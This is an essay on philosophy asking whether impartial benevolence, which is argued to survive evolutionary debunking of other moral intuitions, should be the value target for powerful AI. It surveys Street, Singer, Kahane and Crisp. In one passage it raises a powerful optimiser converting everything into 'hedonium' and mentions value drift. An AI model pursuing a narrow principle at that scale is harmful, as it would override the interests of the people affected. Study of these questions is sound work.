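# Impartial benevolence as a simple alignment target after evolutionary debunking

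## What is the proposal, and what must one know to judge it?

The proposal is that powerful AI systems should act on one moral principle, impartial benevolence, on which agents should promote the good and count equal amounts of it equally, whoever receives them. The argument for choosing this principle over the full mixture of human values is that natural selection seems to explain most of those values without assuming that they are true, but does not seem to explain impartial benevolence.

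Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, called the principle "universal benevolence", and philosophers have debated its standing ever since. The evolutionary criticism of its rivals also has a large literature. Dale and Saad (2024) applied that criticism to AI in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* and called the connection neglected.

### Which values, and how to instil them

The alignment problem is how to get capable AI systems to act on appropriate values. It has a normative part, which is choosing the values, and a technical part, which is making a system act on them. Engineers could choose the right values but build a system that pursues something else, or they could build a system that does exactly what they intended but with badly chosen values.

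Most technical work on alignment treats the question of which values an AI should have as settled and aims at human preferences. Dale and Saad think this may be a mistake. They point out that sociopaths and sadists have preferences too, and argue that, given humanity's moral record, a machine that acted on our preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

An alignment target is the set of values or goals that an AI system is meant to act on. Dale and Saad sort the candidates into four classes:

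- *Psychological* targets are ones that a psychologist could describe without using any moral vocabulary. Example: whatever humans would prefer if they had full information.
- *Procedural* targets are the output of some procedure, such as a referendum on what the system should value.
- *Direct normative* targets state the values outright, in moral terms. Example: benefit all sentient beings.
- *Indirect normative* targets point at the values without stating them. Example: do whatever the true moral theory endorses.

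Impartial benevolence is a direct normative target, and the technical half of the alignment problem looks especially hard for targets of this kind. Social scientists can measure preferences, economists can represent them, and machine learning researchers have techniques for extracting them from behaviour, but there are no comparable tools for "good" and "benefit". Anyone who claims that impartial benevolence is easier to instil therefore has to explain why this first impression is wrong.

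One explanation is that moral and psychological targets overlap. Dale and Saad note that goodness may consist in a mental state such as happiness. If it does, a moral target would also have a psychological description, and perhaps a measurable one. Much of the proposal's appeal depends on whether goodness does consist in such a state.

The right target may also vary with what a system can do. A personal assistant that affects only its owner can reasonably follow the owner's wishes. A system that could shape the entire future should not be guided by one person's whims, and impartial benevolence is a serious candidate for that kind of system.

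### How an origin can undermine a belief

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Then you learn that somebody once slipped you a pill designed to produce exactly this belief. Dale and Saad adapt the story from the philosopher Richard Joyce, and the lesson is that you should stop regarding your belief as justified, because the process behind it had no connection with where baobabs grow. You should not conclude that the belief is false. (As it happens, one species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia. The pill has given you a true belief, and you still had no business holding it.)

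An evolutionary debunking argument puts natural selection in the place of the pill. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form:

1. Causal premise: we believe some moral claim because we have an intuition in its favour, and evolution explains the intuition.
2. Epistemic premise: evolution does not track moral truth.
3. Conclusion: we are not justified in believing the claim.

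One of his examples comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would refuse to push one person onto the track to save the five. Greene's explanation is that our ancestors lived with hand-to-hand violence for a very long time, so selection gave us a strong aversion to it, while indirect ways of killing are too recent to have produced a similar aversion. Singer says it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

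To establish the causal premise, a debunker must show more than that a belief has a cause unrelated to its truth, because every belief has some such causes. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and this does nothing to discredit relativity. The debunker must also show that the unrelated cause rules out a truth-tracking one. In the evolutionary case, Kahane calls this an extremely ambitious empirical claim.

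Ethics is still more vulnerable to debunking than physics, because chains of moral reasons end in intuitions. If someone asks why pain is bad in itself, we can say little more than that it seems so on reflection. If an argument discredits that intuition, the belief may have no other support.

Debunking a belief also removes its justification without justifying the opposite belief, and the beliefs on both sides of a dispute may have origins that discredit them. Suppose natural selection wholly explains why parents think they may favour their own children. That intuition then no longer supports favouring them, but it does not follow that favouring them is wrong or that a stranger's child matters just as much. An argument for impartial benevolence therefore needs positive reasons for it, as well as reasons to doubt competing views.

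How much a debunking argument sweeps away depends on its scope. Cosker-Rowland, in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, distinguishes global arguments, which aim at all ethical beliefs, from local ones, which aim at some. Joyce and the philosopher Sharon Street are the best-known authors of global arguments. Street's reasoning is that selection heavily shaped our values, that nothing suggests a grasp of moral truth helped anyone reproduce, and that it would therefore be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched the truth. Local arguments pick out a narrower victim: retribution, say, or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. The local argument that matters most here is that of de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, who turn evolution against self-interest and partiality and hold that universal benevolence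 escapes. (Partiality means giving extra weight to oneself, one's family, one's group or one's species.)

The proposal needs a local debunking argument, one that undermines only some moral beliefs, to succeed. It also needs every global argument to fail, because if all moral beliefs lose their justification, so does the belief in benevolence. Dale and Saad argue that if a global argument succeeded, nobody could make even a reasonable guess at the right values, and that aligning AI to "whatever the true moral theory endorses" would not help, because the judgement that this is a sensible instruction is itself one of the beliefs under attack. Kahane objects that the local arguments cannot avoid leading to the global one. This is a real difficulty, because the epistemic premise is about evolution in general and is not limited to the intuitions that utilitarians dislike.

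One well-known way to resist these arguments is to reject moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Kahane points out that the arguments presuppose realism. If our attitudes settle what is right, as they settle what is polite, then the fact that evolution shaped them does not undermine our moral beliefs. Street herself rejects realism for this reason. Dale and Saad doubt that this gives complete protection, partly because the claim that morality depends on attitudes is itself a philosophical belief with a history, and a debunker can challenge it too.

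### Impartiality, benevolence and hedonistic utilitarianism

Discussions of this subject often slide between three claims of increasing strength.

Impartiality is the claim that everyone has equal weight. It does not by itself require anyone to do good. A judge who applies a harsh law equally to friends and strangers is impartial, and so is an agent who cares about nobody.

Benevolence adds that one should promote welfare. A review in The Philosophers' Magazine of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's book on Sidgwick describes Sidgwick's version as requiring rational beings to promote the good of everyone generally. Benevolence can also exist without impartiality, as in most loving parents. "Impartial benevolence" combines the two.

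Hedonistic utilitarianism is stronger still. It adds a theory of welfare, that is, of what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Under this theory, hedonism, only pleasure is good for someone and only suffering is bad. Hedonistic utilitarianism also adds an instruction to maximise total pleasure minus total suffering.

An AI system might hold one dose of a medicine that would give its owner's daughter two more good years, or a stranger three. Under impartiality, the system may not count the family tie, but it may toss a coin or give the dose to no one. Under impartial benevolence, it should give the dose to the stranger, provided that three good years are a greater good than two. Under hedonistic utilitarianism, the value of those years depends on how much pleasure they would contain, and the system should sell the dose if the proceeds could produce more pleasure elsewhere.

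The debunking argument supports these claims very unequally. Kahane (2014) reports in *Evolution and Impartiality* that de Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that other thoroughly impartial views may be just as immune to debunking as universal benevolence. If so, the argument favours impartiality in general, and benevolence needs further support. Hedonism needs more still, because universal benevolence does not specify what is good for anyone.

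### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in hand, the case for the proposal comes to this:

1. Natural selection explains why people are partial and why they value many different things for their own sake. Since selection does not track moral truth, the explanation undermines those intuitions.
2. Impartial benevolence escapes this criticism.
3. What escapes the criticism is what we should instil in powerful AI systems.
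4. Because impartial benevolence is simple, it is easier than human values as a whole to specify, to verify and to protect from value drift (changes in what a system pursues, through further training, reflection or new circumstances).
5. So impartial benevolence should be the alignment target.

The argument as a whole has no established author. It combines claims that different people hold for different reasons, and several of those people would reject its conclusion.

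Many people, including Greene, Singer and de Lazari-Radek, defend the part of step 1 that concerns partiality. Pearce's *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* also traces egocentric, ethnocentric and anthropocentric bias to ancestral fitness and calls for an impartial view in ethics, though he wants to achieve it by altering human biology. The part that concerns pluralistic goods (things valued for their own sake besides pleasure, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement) has less support. Kahane's 2011 paper mentions the philosopher Roger Crisp's suggestion that we value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that did so fared better than others, but accomplishment is only one of many such goods. If the others withstand debunking, so does a principle of equal concern for everyone's knowledge, friendship and freedom, which is much less simple than equal concern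 for everyone's pleasure.

Step 2 comes from de Lazari-Radek and Singer and remains in dispute. Andes (2019) replies in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that benevolence is open to debunking too. Crisp (2025) re-examines the whole argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which has the same title as the original paper. Kahane grants the step for the sake of argument but warns that people's opinions about which moral views evolution can explain match their existing beliefs suspiciously well.

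The closest source for step 3 is Dale and Saad's remark that debunking arguments could filter the set of candidate targets. But a filter only removes candidates, and they also allow that debunking might enlarge the set, by lowering our confidence so far that we must take seriously some views we had dismissed. Their practical advice also counts against the proposal. They would rather AI systems err by changing their values too little than too much, because a mistaken change could make a safe system catastrophic, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. Their preferred design is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when agreement is high. They also worry that a system trained to discard prejudice in favour of our own species might go on to discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. They count this as a malfunction, but step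 1 of the argument above implies that the system would be right to discard those beliefs.

Step 4 is an engineering claim, and people can support it without relying on debunking. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that an AI that cares about all sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares about humans alone, but his reason does not involve the evolution of human morals.

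The closest precursor of the whole argument is a chapter by Dietrich (2011) in *Homo sapiens 2.0*. He writes that evolution left humans with strong preferences for kin, for their own group and for mating, and that these preferences lie behind much of the harm that ordinary people do. Machines would have no such past, and if they were given sympathy, they would at once complete what he calls the Copernican turn, the recognition that others matter as oneself does. This argument resembles steps 1, 3 and 5, but Dietrich objects to our evolved preferences on moral grounds. He takes it as known that their results are wrong, and never argues that their origin leaves us without justification. He also concludes that humans should bring about their own extinction once they have built machines better than themselves, which the five steps do not require.

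Other writers who connect evolution with alignment tend to use evolution the opposite way, as a guide to what AI should value. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* looks to the field for a definition of "human values" that includes a theory of when people get their own values wrong. *Against Coercion* (2026) leaves open whether the evolved moral sense tracks anything real, and hopes that AI might acquire a human-friendly version of it by evolving in a similar way. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) identifies a minimal moral core, avoiding suffering and promoting welfare, but warns against treating morality as a fixed target for optimisation.

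That warning relates to a gap in the argument, which is that none of the first four steps concerns what a very capable system would do with the principle. A principle could survive debunking and be easy to instil, yet still lead a powerful optimiser to convert everything within reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for the resources used. Step 5 therefore needs the further premise that the results of acting on impartial benevolence at that scale would be acceptable.

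## Why might impartial benevolence survive when other moral intuitions do not?

### Sidgwick's two principles

Sidgwick ended *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) with a conflict he could not resolve between two principles that seemed self-evident to him. Egoism is the view that people have reason only to maximise their own good, and utilitarianism is the view that they have reason only to maximise well-being overall. The two conflict whenever what is best for a person is not what is best overall. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason, and he thought it left ethics without a rational answer in those cases.

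In a review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's 2014 defense of Sidgwick, Bart Schultz recalls that Sidgwick spent much of his life on psychical research, hoping to find support for a rational form of theism. A just God could have removed the conflict between self-interest and impartial benevolence by rewarding virtue in the end.

The utilitarian side depends on what Sidgwick called an axiom of benevolence, under which each of us must give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about. According to Schultz, the book finds two insights in this. The first is that no individual's good matters more than another's from "the point of view of the universe". The second is that a rational being must aim at good generally, not only at a part of it. An egoist can accept the first and reject the second. He may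 agree that his own good has no special importance from the universe's point of view, but ask why that should govern what he does when he doesn't live his life from that point of view.

### Street's dilemma

De Lazari-Radek and Singer hope to break the tie with an evolutionary argument that Street (2006) designed to undermine both sides. Street's paper, *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with judgements that people make in nearly every culture: that we have reason to do what promotes our survival, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay help with help. No culture rests on the opposite judgements, such as the idea that we owe strangers more than our children, or that someone's kindness is a reason to harm them. Natural selection would explain this pattern, since creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants.

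Street thinks that natural selection shaped basic tendencies, such as the pull a bird might feel towards feeding its chicks, and not moral judgements directly. Our ancestors' reflective judgements grew out of those tendencies later and are not encoded in genes. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, our considered moral judgements would be different too.

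A moral realist has to explain how selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, our values could match the moral truth only by luck, just as a boat steered by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Street argues that reflection would not solve this problem if selection contaminated all our values, because we reflect on values by testing some of them against others, and those would be contaminated too.

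Suppose instead that evolution's influence on our moral judgements is related to moral truth, because ancestors who could see moral truths did better than those who could not. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, moral judgements helped our ancestors because of the behaviour they produced, so the explanation doesn't require moral truths. For example, parents who believe that their children matter will feed them, which helps the children survive whether or not the belief is true.

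Some realists think they can answer the dilemma directly. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can safely deny the relation if a particular normative claim is true, and safely assert it if the claim is false. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede much more to Street. They accept that her argument discredits a large part of ordinary morality, and they look for a principle that it does not discredit.

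### The case for an exception

Sidgwick faced an early version of the challenge. Darwin had suggested that if we lived as bees do, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. According to Crisp, Sidgwick answered that this might cast doubt on particular common-sense duties but does not affect the abstract utilitarian principle.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer turn that answer into a test. In the version that appears in their book, an intuition has the highest possible reliability when it meets three conditions:

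1. Careful reflection leads to a conviction that it is self-evident.
2. Other careful thinkers agree with it independently.
3. Nobody can plausibly explain it as the product of a psychological process that does not track truth.

Sidgwick had already required something like the conditions about reflection and agreement. The condition about origins is new. Evolution bears on whether an intuition meets it, and an intuition that fails it deserves less trust.

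Egoism holds up well on reflection, which is why it troubled Sidgwick so much, but its evolutionary origin undermines it. Creatures that look after themselves live to have offspring and protect them, so selection would have convinced us that our own good comes first whether or not it does. The belief that we owe more to our own children is undermined in the same way.

Impartial benevolence is supposed to survive debunking because natural selection should have worked against it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a reply to critics, point out that for most of our evolutionary history our ancestors lived in groups of typically no more than 200 people. They would expect selection to favour concern for oneself, kin, cooperative partners and other group members, but not for outsiders who will never return the favour. Yet people in many times and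 places have come to believe that the good of such outsiders counts equally. Singer and de Lazari-Radek therefore suggest that this belief came from reasoning rather than selection.

Even if reasoning leads people to a principle that reduces their number of offspring, selection may have been unable to remove that use of reasoning without losing the useful ones. Our ancestors needed reasoning to solve problems that bore on survival. The same capacity also lets people do advanced physics and mathematics, which helped no one on the savannah, and perhaps lets them grasp moral truths. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also include in reason the ability to reject arbitrary distinctions, which suggests how a general reasoner might arrive at impartiality. My pain matters to me because it is mine, and you can say the same of yours. If "mine" does not pick out anything special about the pain, I have no reason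 to think that yours matters less.

They admit that different kinds of reasoning may not form a package. According to Schultz, they grant that evolution tends to work piecemeal, that mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain, and that moral reasoning may be at least as distinct. If research showed that there is no package, this part of their argument would fail.

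Street had already argued against the idea that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability. A capacity to grasp moral truths would have to be sophisticated and specialised, she argues, and such capacities do not arise by accident, just as the human eye did not emerge as a side effect of selection for something else. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can fairly answer that this assumes what they deny, that moral insight requires a specialised capacity, and that we don't suppose calculus requires one.

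However, a contrast that Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves draw weakens the comparison with mathematics. They say that an ancestor whose arithmetic did not track the truth would have been worse off for it, whereas holding only true moral principles brought no such advantage. They use the contrast against egoists, but it applies to benevolence too. People's success in counting gives us some reason to trust them when they go on to more advanced mathematics, but our ancestors' moral reasoning never faced a comparable test. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, makes a related objection. If belief in benevolence is a by-product of a useful capacity, then we can already explain why people hold it without assuming that it is true. The package account shows how humans *could* have come to grasp moral truths, not that they did.

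The account also explains the impartiality in Sidgwick's axiom better than the benevolence. General reasoning could well lead someone to reject arbitrary distinctions between people. It is much less clear how it would lead them to aim at anyone's good, since an agent who cares about nobody is also impartial.

### Emotion and calculation

Singer had earlier attacked rival intuitions by a different route. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he objected to the habit of rejecting a moral theory because its verdicts clash with our intuitions about cases, and drew on Greene's brain-imaging studies of the trolley problem. Greene predicted that people who considered pushing a stranger off a footbridge would show more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than people who considered throwing a switch. He also predicted that the minority who approved of pushing would take longer to answer,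 because they had to overcome an emotion. Both predictions held, and although Singer called the results preliminary, he argued that if such intuitions are a residue of our evolutionary history, it is unclear why they should count against a theory.

Singer did not claim that evolution supports utilitarianism. He thought selection explains our sense of duty to kin and to those who help us, but neither justifies nor refutes it. He was criticising "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting theories and considered judgements to each other until they fit. Singer thought the method treats our judgements as data, like readings from an instrument, when they may only reflect how we came to think as we do.

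Greene goes further in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* and criticises deontology, the family of moral theories that emphasise rules and hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. He argues that deontological philosophy is largely a rationalisation of emotional reactions, while consequentialist thinking is more likely to involve genuine moral reasoning, though he warns that the argument is speculative. In *Moral Tribes* he applies a coincidence argument like Street's to punishment. He thinks that if wrongdoers really deserve to suffer, it is a remarkable coincidence that this truth matches the feelings natural selection gave us to stabilise cooperation.

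Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, objects that the better versions of these arguments do not depend on brain scans. Emotions can respond to things that matter, so it would be a poor inference for Greene to treat a judgement as unreliable because emotion drives it. The argument might instead start from a moral premise about which features of a case are relevant, such as Singer's remark that it makes no difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. If we accept that premise, we already have a reason to discount the aversion to pushing, and the scans neither add to that reason nor give us grounds for accepting the premise.

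The trolley studies also provide limited evidence about impartial benevolence, because the people at risk in the standard cases are all strangers. Someone who would push one stranger to save five is willing to trade lives, but she might still value her daughter's life above a stranger's.

### Is egoism any easier to explain?

Crisp accepts that benevolence withstands Street's argument but thinks that egoism withstands it just as well. Selection would produce creatures that care about themselves and their kin, rather than pure egoists or saints. Asked whether he would lay down his life for his brother, the biologist J.B.S. Haldane said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins. Full brothers share on average half their genes and first cousins an eighth, so either group carries as many copies of his genes as he does.

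Haldane's two brothers or eight cousins are the break-even point. A man who wanted only to propagate his genes would die to save three brothers or nine cousins. An egoist would not die to save any number of them, unless his own happiness depended on theirs. Under impartial benevolence, he should die to save two strangers if their lives would go about as well as his. So both egoism and impartial benevolence depart from what selection favours.

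Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede this but deny that the departures are equally large. What is good for me is usually good for my genes too, and the two conflict mainly when my interests clash with those of my relatives. Even then, it is hard to calculate which choice is better for my genes, because if I save myself I may go on to help my relatives or have more children. Sacrifice for unrelated strangers is usually clearly bad for my genes. They seem right about this, which gives some support to their view that egoism has the more suspicious origin. They call the overall argument "persuasive but not decisive".

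However, the argument does the most damage to common-sense morality, the moderately partial view that most people hold. Selection explains the conviction that my interests and my family's count for *more* better than it explains the egoist's claim that nothing else counts at all. Crisp thinks common-sense morality still has some defence. Sidgwick denied that it is self-evident that parents have a greater duty to their own children than to other people whose happiness they can affect just as much. Crisp calls this denial remarkable and suspects that the great majority of rational people would disagree with it.

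The philosopher Brad Hooker looked for a common-sense principle with no evolutionary explanation. He suggested that, other things being equal, we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative before a small benefit to a young, fertile one. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that this follows from benevolence, because it only requires us to prefer the larger benefit. If Hooker added that the old relative also comes before a stranger who would benefit even more, they would explain this by saying that we learn morality from our parents and elders, who have an interest in teaching us to favour parents and elders.

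The condition about agreement is harder to meet. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer the charge of coincidence partly by saying that if benevolence is a truth of reason, rational beings should tend to converge on it, and they cite leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp observes that these traditions tie beneficence to social roles or to reciprocity, and that what they share is far from the abstract principle that everyone's good counts equally. An egoist could make the same argument from convergence, since many of these traditions treat some self-love as reasonable or even as a duty. The traditions do agree on helping others, but not on counting everyone equally, which is the agreement the argument needs.

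### Could something other than reason explain benevolence?

Benevolence passes the condition about origins only if no other process accounts for it, and Andes thinks one does. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgements are mostly emotional reactions and that people come up with reasons for them afterwards. If Haidt is right, a philosopher who finds benevolence self-evident may be putting a feeling into words. Andes adds that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Haidt to discredit other intuitions but do not consider what his general theory implies for their own.

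The feeling may be sympathy. Selection gave us concern for children, relatives and companions, but that concern can extend to others, as when a photograph of a stranger's child upsets us. Crisp once suggested that universal benevolence extends our evolved concern for others, just as egoism extends our concern for ourselves. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that selection would not have produced concern for people outside the group. But Crisp's suggestion requires only that selection produced concern for some people without strictly limiting it to them, and that people later generalised it.

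Sympathy alone will not yield the whole principle. It fades with distance and favours the one face in the photograph over the thousands outside the frame, whereas the principle gives all of them the same weight. Something has to level out those differences, and reasoning about consistency is a good candidate. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could claim this as a victory. It would be an incomplete one, because reason would have supplied only the equality. The thought that anybody's welfare matters in the first place would still come from evolved feeling, and that is the material that Street regards as contaminated. (Kahane argues that the conviction that suffering is bad is exposed in just this way.)

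Reputation and cooperation could also explain why impartial benevolence appeals to people. Street includes the judgement that altruists deserve admiration and reward among those that selection explains. Almost everyone gains from having altruistic neighbours, so almost everyone has a motive to praise altruism and to teach it to other people's children. Professing a principle of concern for all is also good for a person's reputation, and is especially advantageous if she seldom has to act on it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can hardly rule out explanations of this type, because they used one themselves when they traced the favouring of parents to the interests of parents.

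Reputation and sympathy explain why people profess benevolence better than they explain why a few people give away most of what they own. They also struggle to explain why the principle covers every creature capable of having a good, including animals that can neither repay a kindness nor tell others about it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer make a similar point against attempts to explain altruism by its benefit to the species. These are reasons to think that reputation and sympathy do not explain everything, but they do not show that only insight into moral truth could explain the rest.

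Andes considers another objection more important. De Lazari-Radek and Singer are rational intuitionists, who believe that we know the basic moral truths by understanding them, as we know that 7 + 5 = 12. They also accept that finding a cause for such a belief does not prove it irrational. An egoist can say the same about egoism. Andes concludes that debunking defeats either both principles or neither, and that Sidgwick's dualism remains. This seems too strong. On the condition about origins, a suspicious history lowers an intuition's credibility without destroying it, and can lower the credibility of egoism more than that of benevolence. But the difference is then one of degree, and may be small.

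### One reason among others

Crisp earlier defended something like Sidgwick's dualism, but has since moved closer to their position. In 2025 he asks us to imagine a choice between two acts that involve the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that the extra happiness is a reason to choose the act that produces it. He then imagines two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does well. Here he feels more inclined to debunk the thought that he should favour himself.

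The main difference is that the happiness case concerns value, while the other concerns identity. Evolution matters less to the contrast, since Crisp holds that it gave us both some benevolence and some self-interest. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants will throw value away for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice themselves freely and don't think it matters who benefits. The wasteful inhabitants seem less rational to him.

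Crisp also thinks that egoism depends on a view of the self that may not withstand reflection. If there is no self beyond a stream of experiences, "good for me" becomes harder to make sense of. But this argument also raises a problem for benevolence. If we give up selves altogether, Crisp says, we may have to give up actions and reasons as well. The utilitarian could still say that the world would be better if it contained more well-being, but that would then give no one a reason to do anything.

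Crisp puts all this forward tentatively. Equally well-informed and careful philosophers disagree with him, and he believes that one should suspend judgement in such cases. The benevolent principle may still seem true to him, but he should stop believing that this impression is more accurate than his opponents'. He recommends that philosophers pause the debate over which moral theory is correct and study how we come to hold moral beliefs and why we disagree.

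The principle that Crisp finds undeniable is also far weaker than utilitarianism. Write W(x) for the total welfare that an option x would produce. An instruction to maximise welfare requires choosing x over y whenever W(x) is greater than W(y), whatever else is true of them. Crisp's example supports only the claim that there is more reason to choose x when W(x) is greater than W(y) and the two options are *alike in every other morally relevant respect*. Suppose someone ranks options by W(x) − kR(x), where R(x) is the number of rights that the option violates and k is the weight she gives to each violation. She satisfies Crisp's principle whether k is one or a billion. So does someone who would never violate a right and consults welfare only to break ties. A father who favours his own children also satisfies it, provided that he counts family ties among the other morally relevant respects.

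The principle is hard to reject because Crisp can reply to almost any counterexample that other things were not equal. But since it applies only when everything else is equal, it seldom settles anything. In the case of the dose of medicine that would give its owner's daughter two more years or a stranger three, the options differ in a family tie as well as in welfare, so the principle doesn't apply. It would settle a choice between giving the same stranger two years and giving her three.

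Crisp means something slightly stronger, that greater happiness always provides *a* reason, which others may outweigh. But this doesn't specify how much weight the reason has, and his example does not quite establish that claim. A consideration that decides between options when all else is equal might count for nothing when other things differ. Many people would say, for example, that a torturer's enjoyment does not make torture even slightly more acceptable.

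De Lazari-Radek and Singer want benevolence to be the only reason for action. They accept that if you knowingly order the sorbet flavour you like less, you do something wrong, though not very wrong, because you bring less pleasure into the world. The philosopher Derek Parfit preferred the view that partial and impartial reasons both carry weight. If you could save either yourself or a stranger who would live slightly longer, he thought your strong reason to go on living could outweigh the weak reason to make the outcome slightly better. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that only intuition supports him, and that they have debunked the intuition. To show that benevolence is the only reason, and not just one of several, their debunking argument would have to reduce the weight of every competing reason to zero. By their own description it is not decisive even against self-interest, and they would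 have to repeat it for promises, rights, fairness and desert.

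## Does the surviving principle say what to promote?

Suppose evolutionary debunking discredits every moral belief except impartial benevolence. An agent who held only that belief would still not know what to do, because she would have to give everyone's good equal weight without knowing what anyone's good consists in. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede this near the end of their 2012 paper, where they write that without a theory of welfare the principle is "empty of content".

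Suppose a patient asks her doctor whether she is dying. She is, and the truth will make her last months miserable. If welfare consists in pleasure, impartial benevolence favours a comforting lie, other effects aside. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, it favours the truth, because that is what she asked for. If suffering improves a life, her misery is a further reason to tell her. In each case the doctor could be impartial, since she would treat any other patient the same way.

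### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane thinks that nobody can fill this gap without undoing the argument against partiality. His dilemma runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a belief loses its justification when natural selection explains it. Then we should give up our belief in partiality, but also our belief that pain is bad.
2. Suppose that something protects the belief that pain is bad. Then it protects belief in partiality too.

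Few evaluative beliefs are as easy to explain by selection as the belief that pain is bad. Kahane quotes Street, who asks us to imagine a creature that relished breaking its bones. Such a creature would leave few descendants. Explaining why animals mind being burned takes almost no guesswork, whereas the evolutionary case for impartial benevolence requires guesses about ancestral groups and about whether having one kind of reasoning means having others. The belief about pain therefore fails de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own condition about origins, and they do not dispute the evolutionary explanation in their 2012 paper.

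On the first horn, they keep only the conditional claim that if anything is good for individuals, we should count it equally. Sidgwick had feared that the conflict between egoism and benevolence would reduce the "Cosmos of Duty" to chaos. Kahane remarks that their argument prevents this chaos only by leaving the cosmos empty of duties.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer first answered that if every theory of welfare has a debunking explanation, none has the advantage of being the only one to escape debunking, and one of them may still be true. Kahane replies that debunking not only puts the theories on equal terms but also removes the grounds for all of them. He imagines members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, and who then discover that they believe in his greatness only because they were brainwashed. After that discovery, they should not go back to arguing about what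 makes him great.

Some theories of welfare are also easier to debunk than others. Selection readily explains the belief that pleasure is good, and almost as readily the belief that getting what we want is good. It does much less to explain the view that the good life consists in ascetic contemplation, celibate communion with God, or an aesthetic perfection that might even include delight in pain. Someone who removed all evolved influence from her ethics might therefore combine impartial benevolence with a theory of welfare very remote from ordinary life. She would be a kind of utilitarian who saw nothing bad in suffering. Kahane adds that it would be odd if removing that influence led exactly to a theory that some philosophers already held.

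Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, tries to defend de Lazari-Radek and Singer but describes the threat even more starkly. By their standards, he says, the belief that pain is good would be better justified than the belief that it is bad. This goes too far, because a belief needs positive support as well as a respectable origin, and hardly anyone who reflects on pain finds it self-evidently good. Ascetic views may also have discreditable origins since, as Kahane notes, they may serve some social function. More likely, no theory of welfare would have enough support, and impartial benevolence would give no guidance.

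### Can anything protect the belief about pain alone?

To escape the dilemma, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need a defence of the belief that pain is bad that does not also work for partiality.

In their 2014 book they deny that selection favoured the belief that pain is bad. They argue that pain already feels bad enough to make a creature avoid it, so the belief would have brought no reproductive advantage. They contrast it with the belief that incest is wrong, which could restrain people who felt tempted. Jaquet replies that the two cases are more alike. Most people feel disgust at incest, which already motivates them to avoid it, while masochists and ascetics show that the way pain and pleasure feel is not always enough to make people avoid one and seek the other. He adds that selection can explain a belief that was never useful. If selection gave us an aversion to pain, and the aversion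 led to the belief that pain is bad, then the belief still comes from a process that has nothing to do with its truth.

Their defence would also protect partiality from debunking. Parents who love their children will feed them even if they don't believe that their own children matter more, so that belief would have brought no evolutionary advantage either.

Kahane has a further reason to think that debunking undermines both beliefs or neither. Putting itself first helps a creature survive only if it has some idea of what is good for it. A creature that put itself first but thought injury was good for it would soon die. So if selection produced our partiality, it must also have produced some view of welfare, which surely included the badness of pain.

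Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, challenges the evolutionary explanation more deeply. He agrees that a creature which already hates pain gains little from believing that pain is bad. The belief might even be harmful if it made the creature so intent on relief that it neglected its offspring. The evolutionary explanation therefore has to account for the hatred itself. On the usual account, injuries hurt, and creatures that hated the feeling avoided injury and survived. Bramble asks why injuries hurt at all. Perhaps they once didn't, and all creatures hated pain from the start. A random mutation could then have made injury painful for some of them, who learned to avoid it and left more descendants. In that case, selection favored creatures whose injuries hurt, but it did not produce their hatred of pain. Bramble suggests that the hatred was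 a response to the badness of pain, which may be so obvious that even simple creatures cannot miss it.

If Bramble is right, the dilemma fails, because this defence does not extend to partiality. But he also describes a rival hypothesis that would debunk the belief. Painful injuries and the hatred of pain might have evolved together, because it is easier to evolve one hated feeling that signals many dangers than a separate aversion to each. Bramble objects that any feeling could then have served as the signal, and a mere wish for it to stop would have been enough, whereas pain seems to *deserve* our hatred.

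A mere wish would probably not have been enough. A hungry animal with a broken leg has many wishes, and pain protects the leg only if it overrides most of them, so we should expect selection to produce pain that feels as though it must stop. Bramble's hypothesis also requires that creatures felt pain before pain had any connection with injury, and he offers no evidence that they did. He shows that Street's example could have another explanation, but gives little reason to prefer his.

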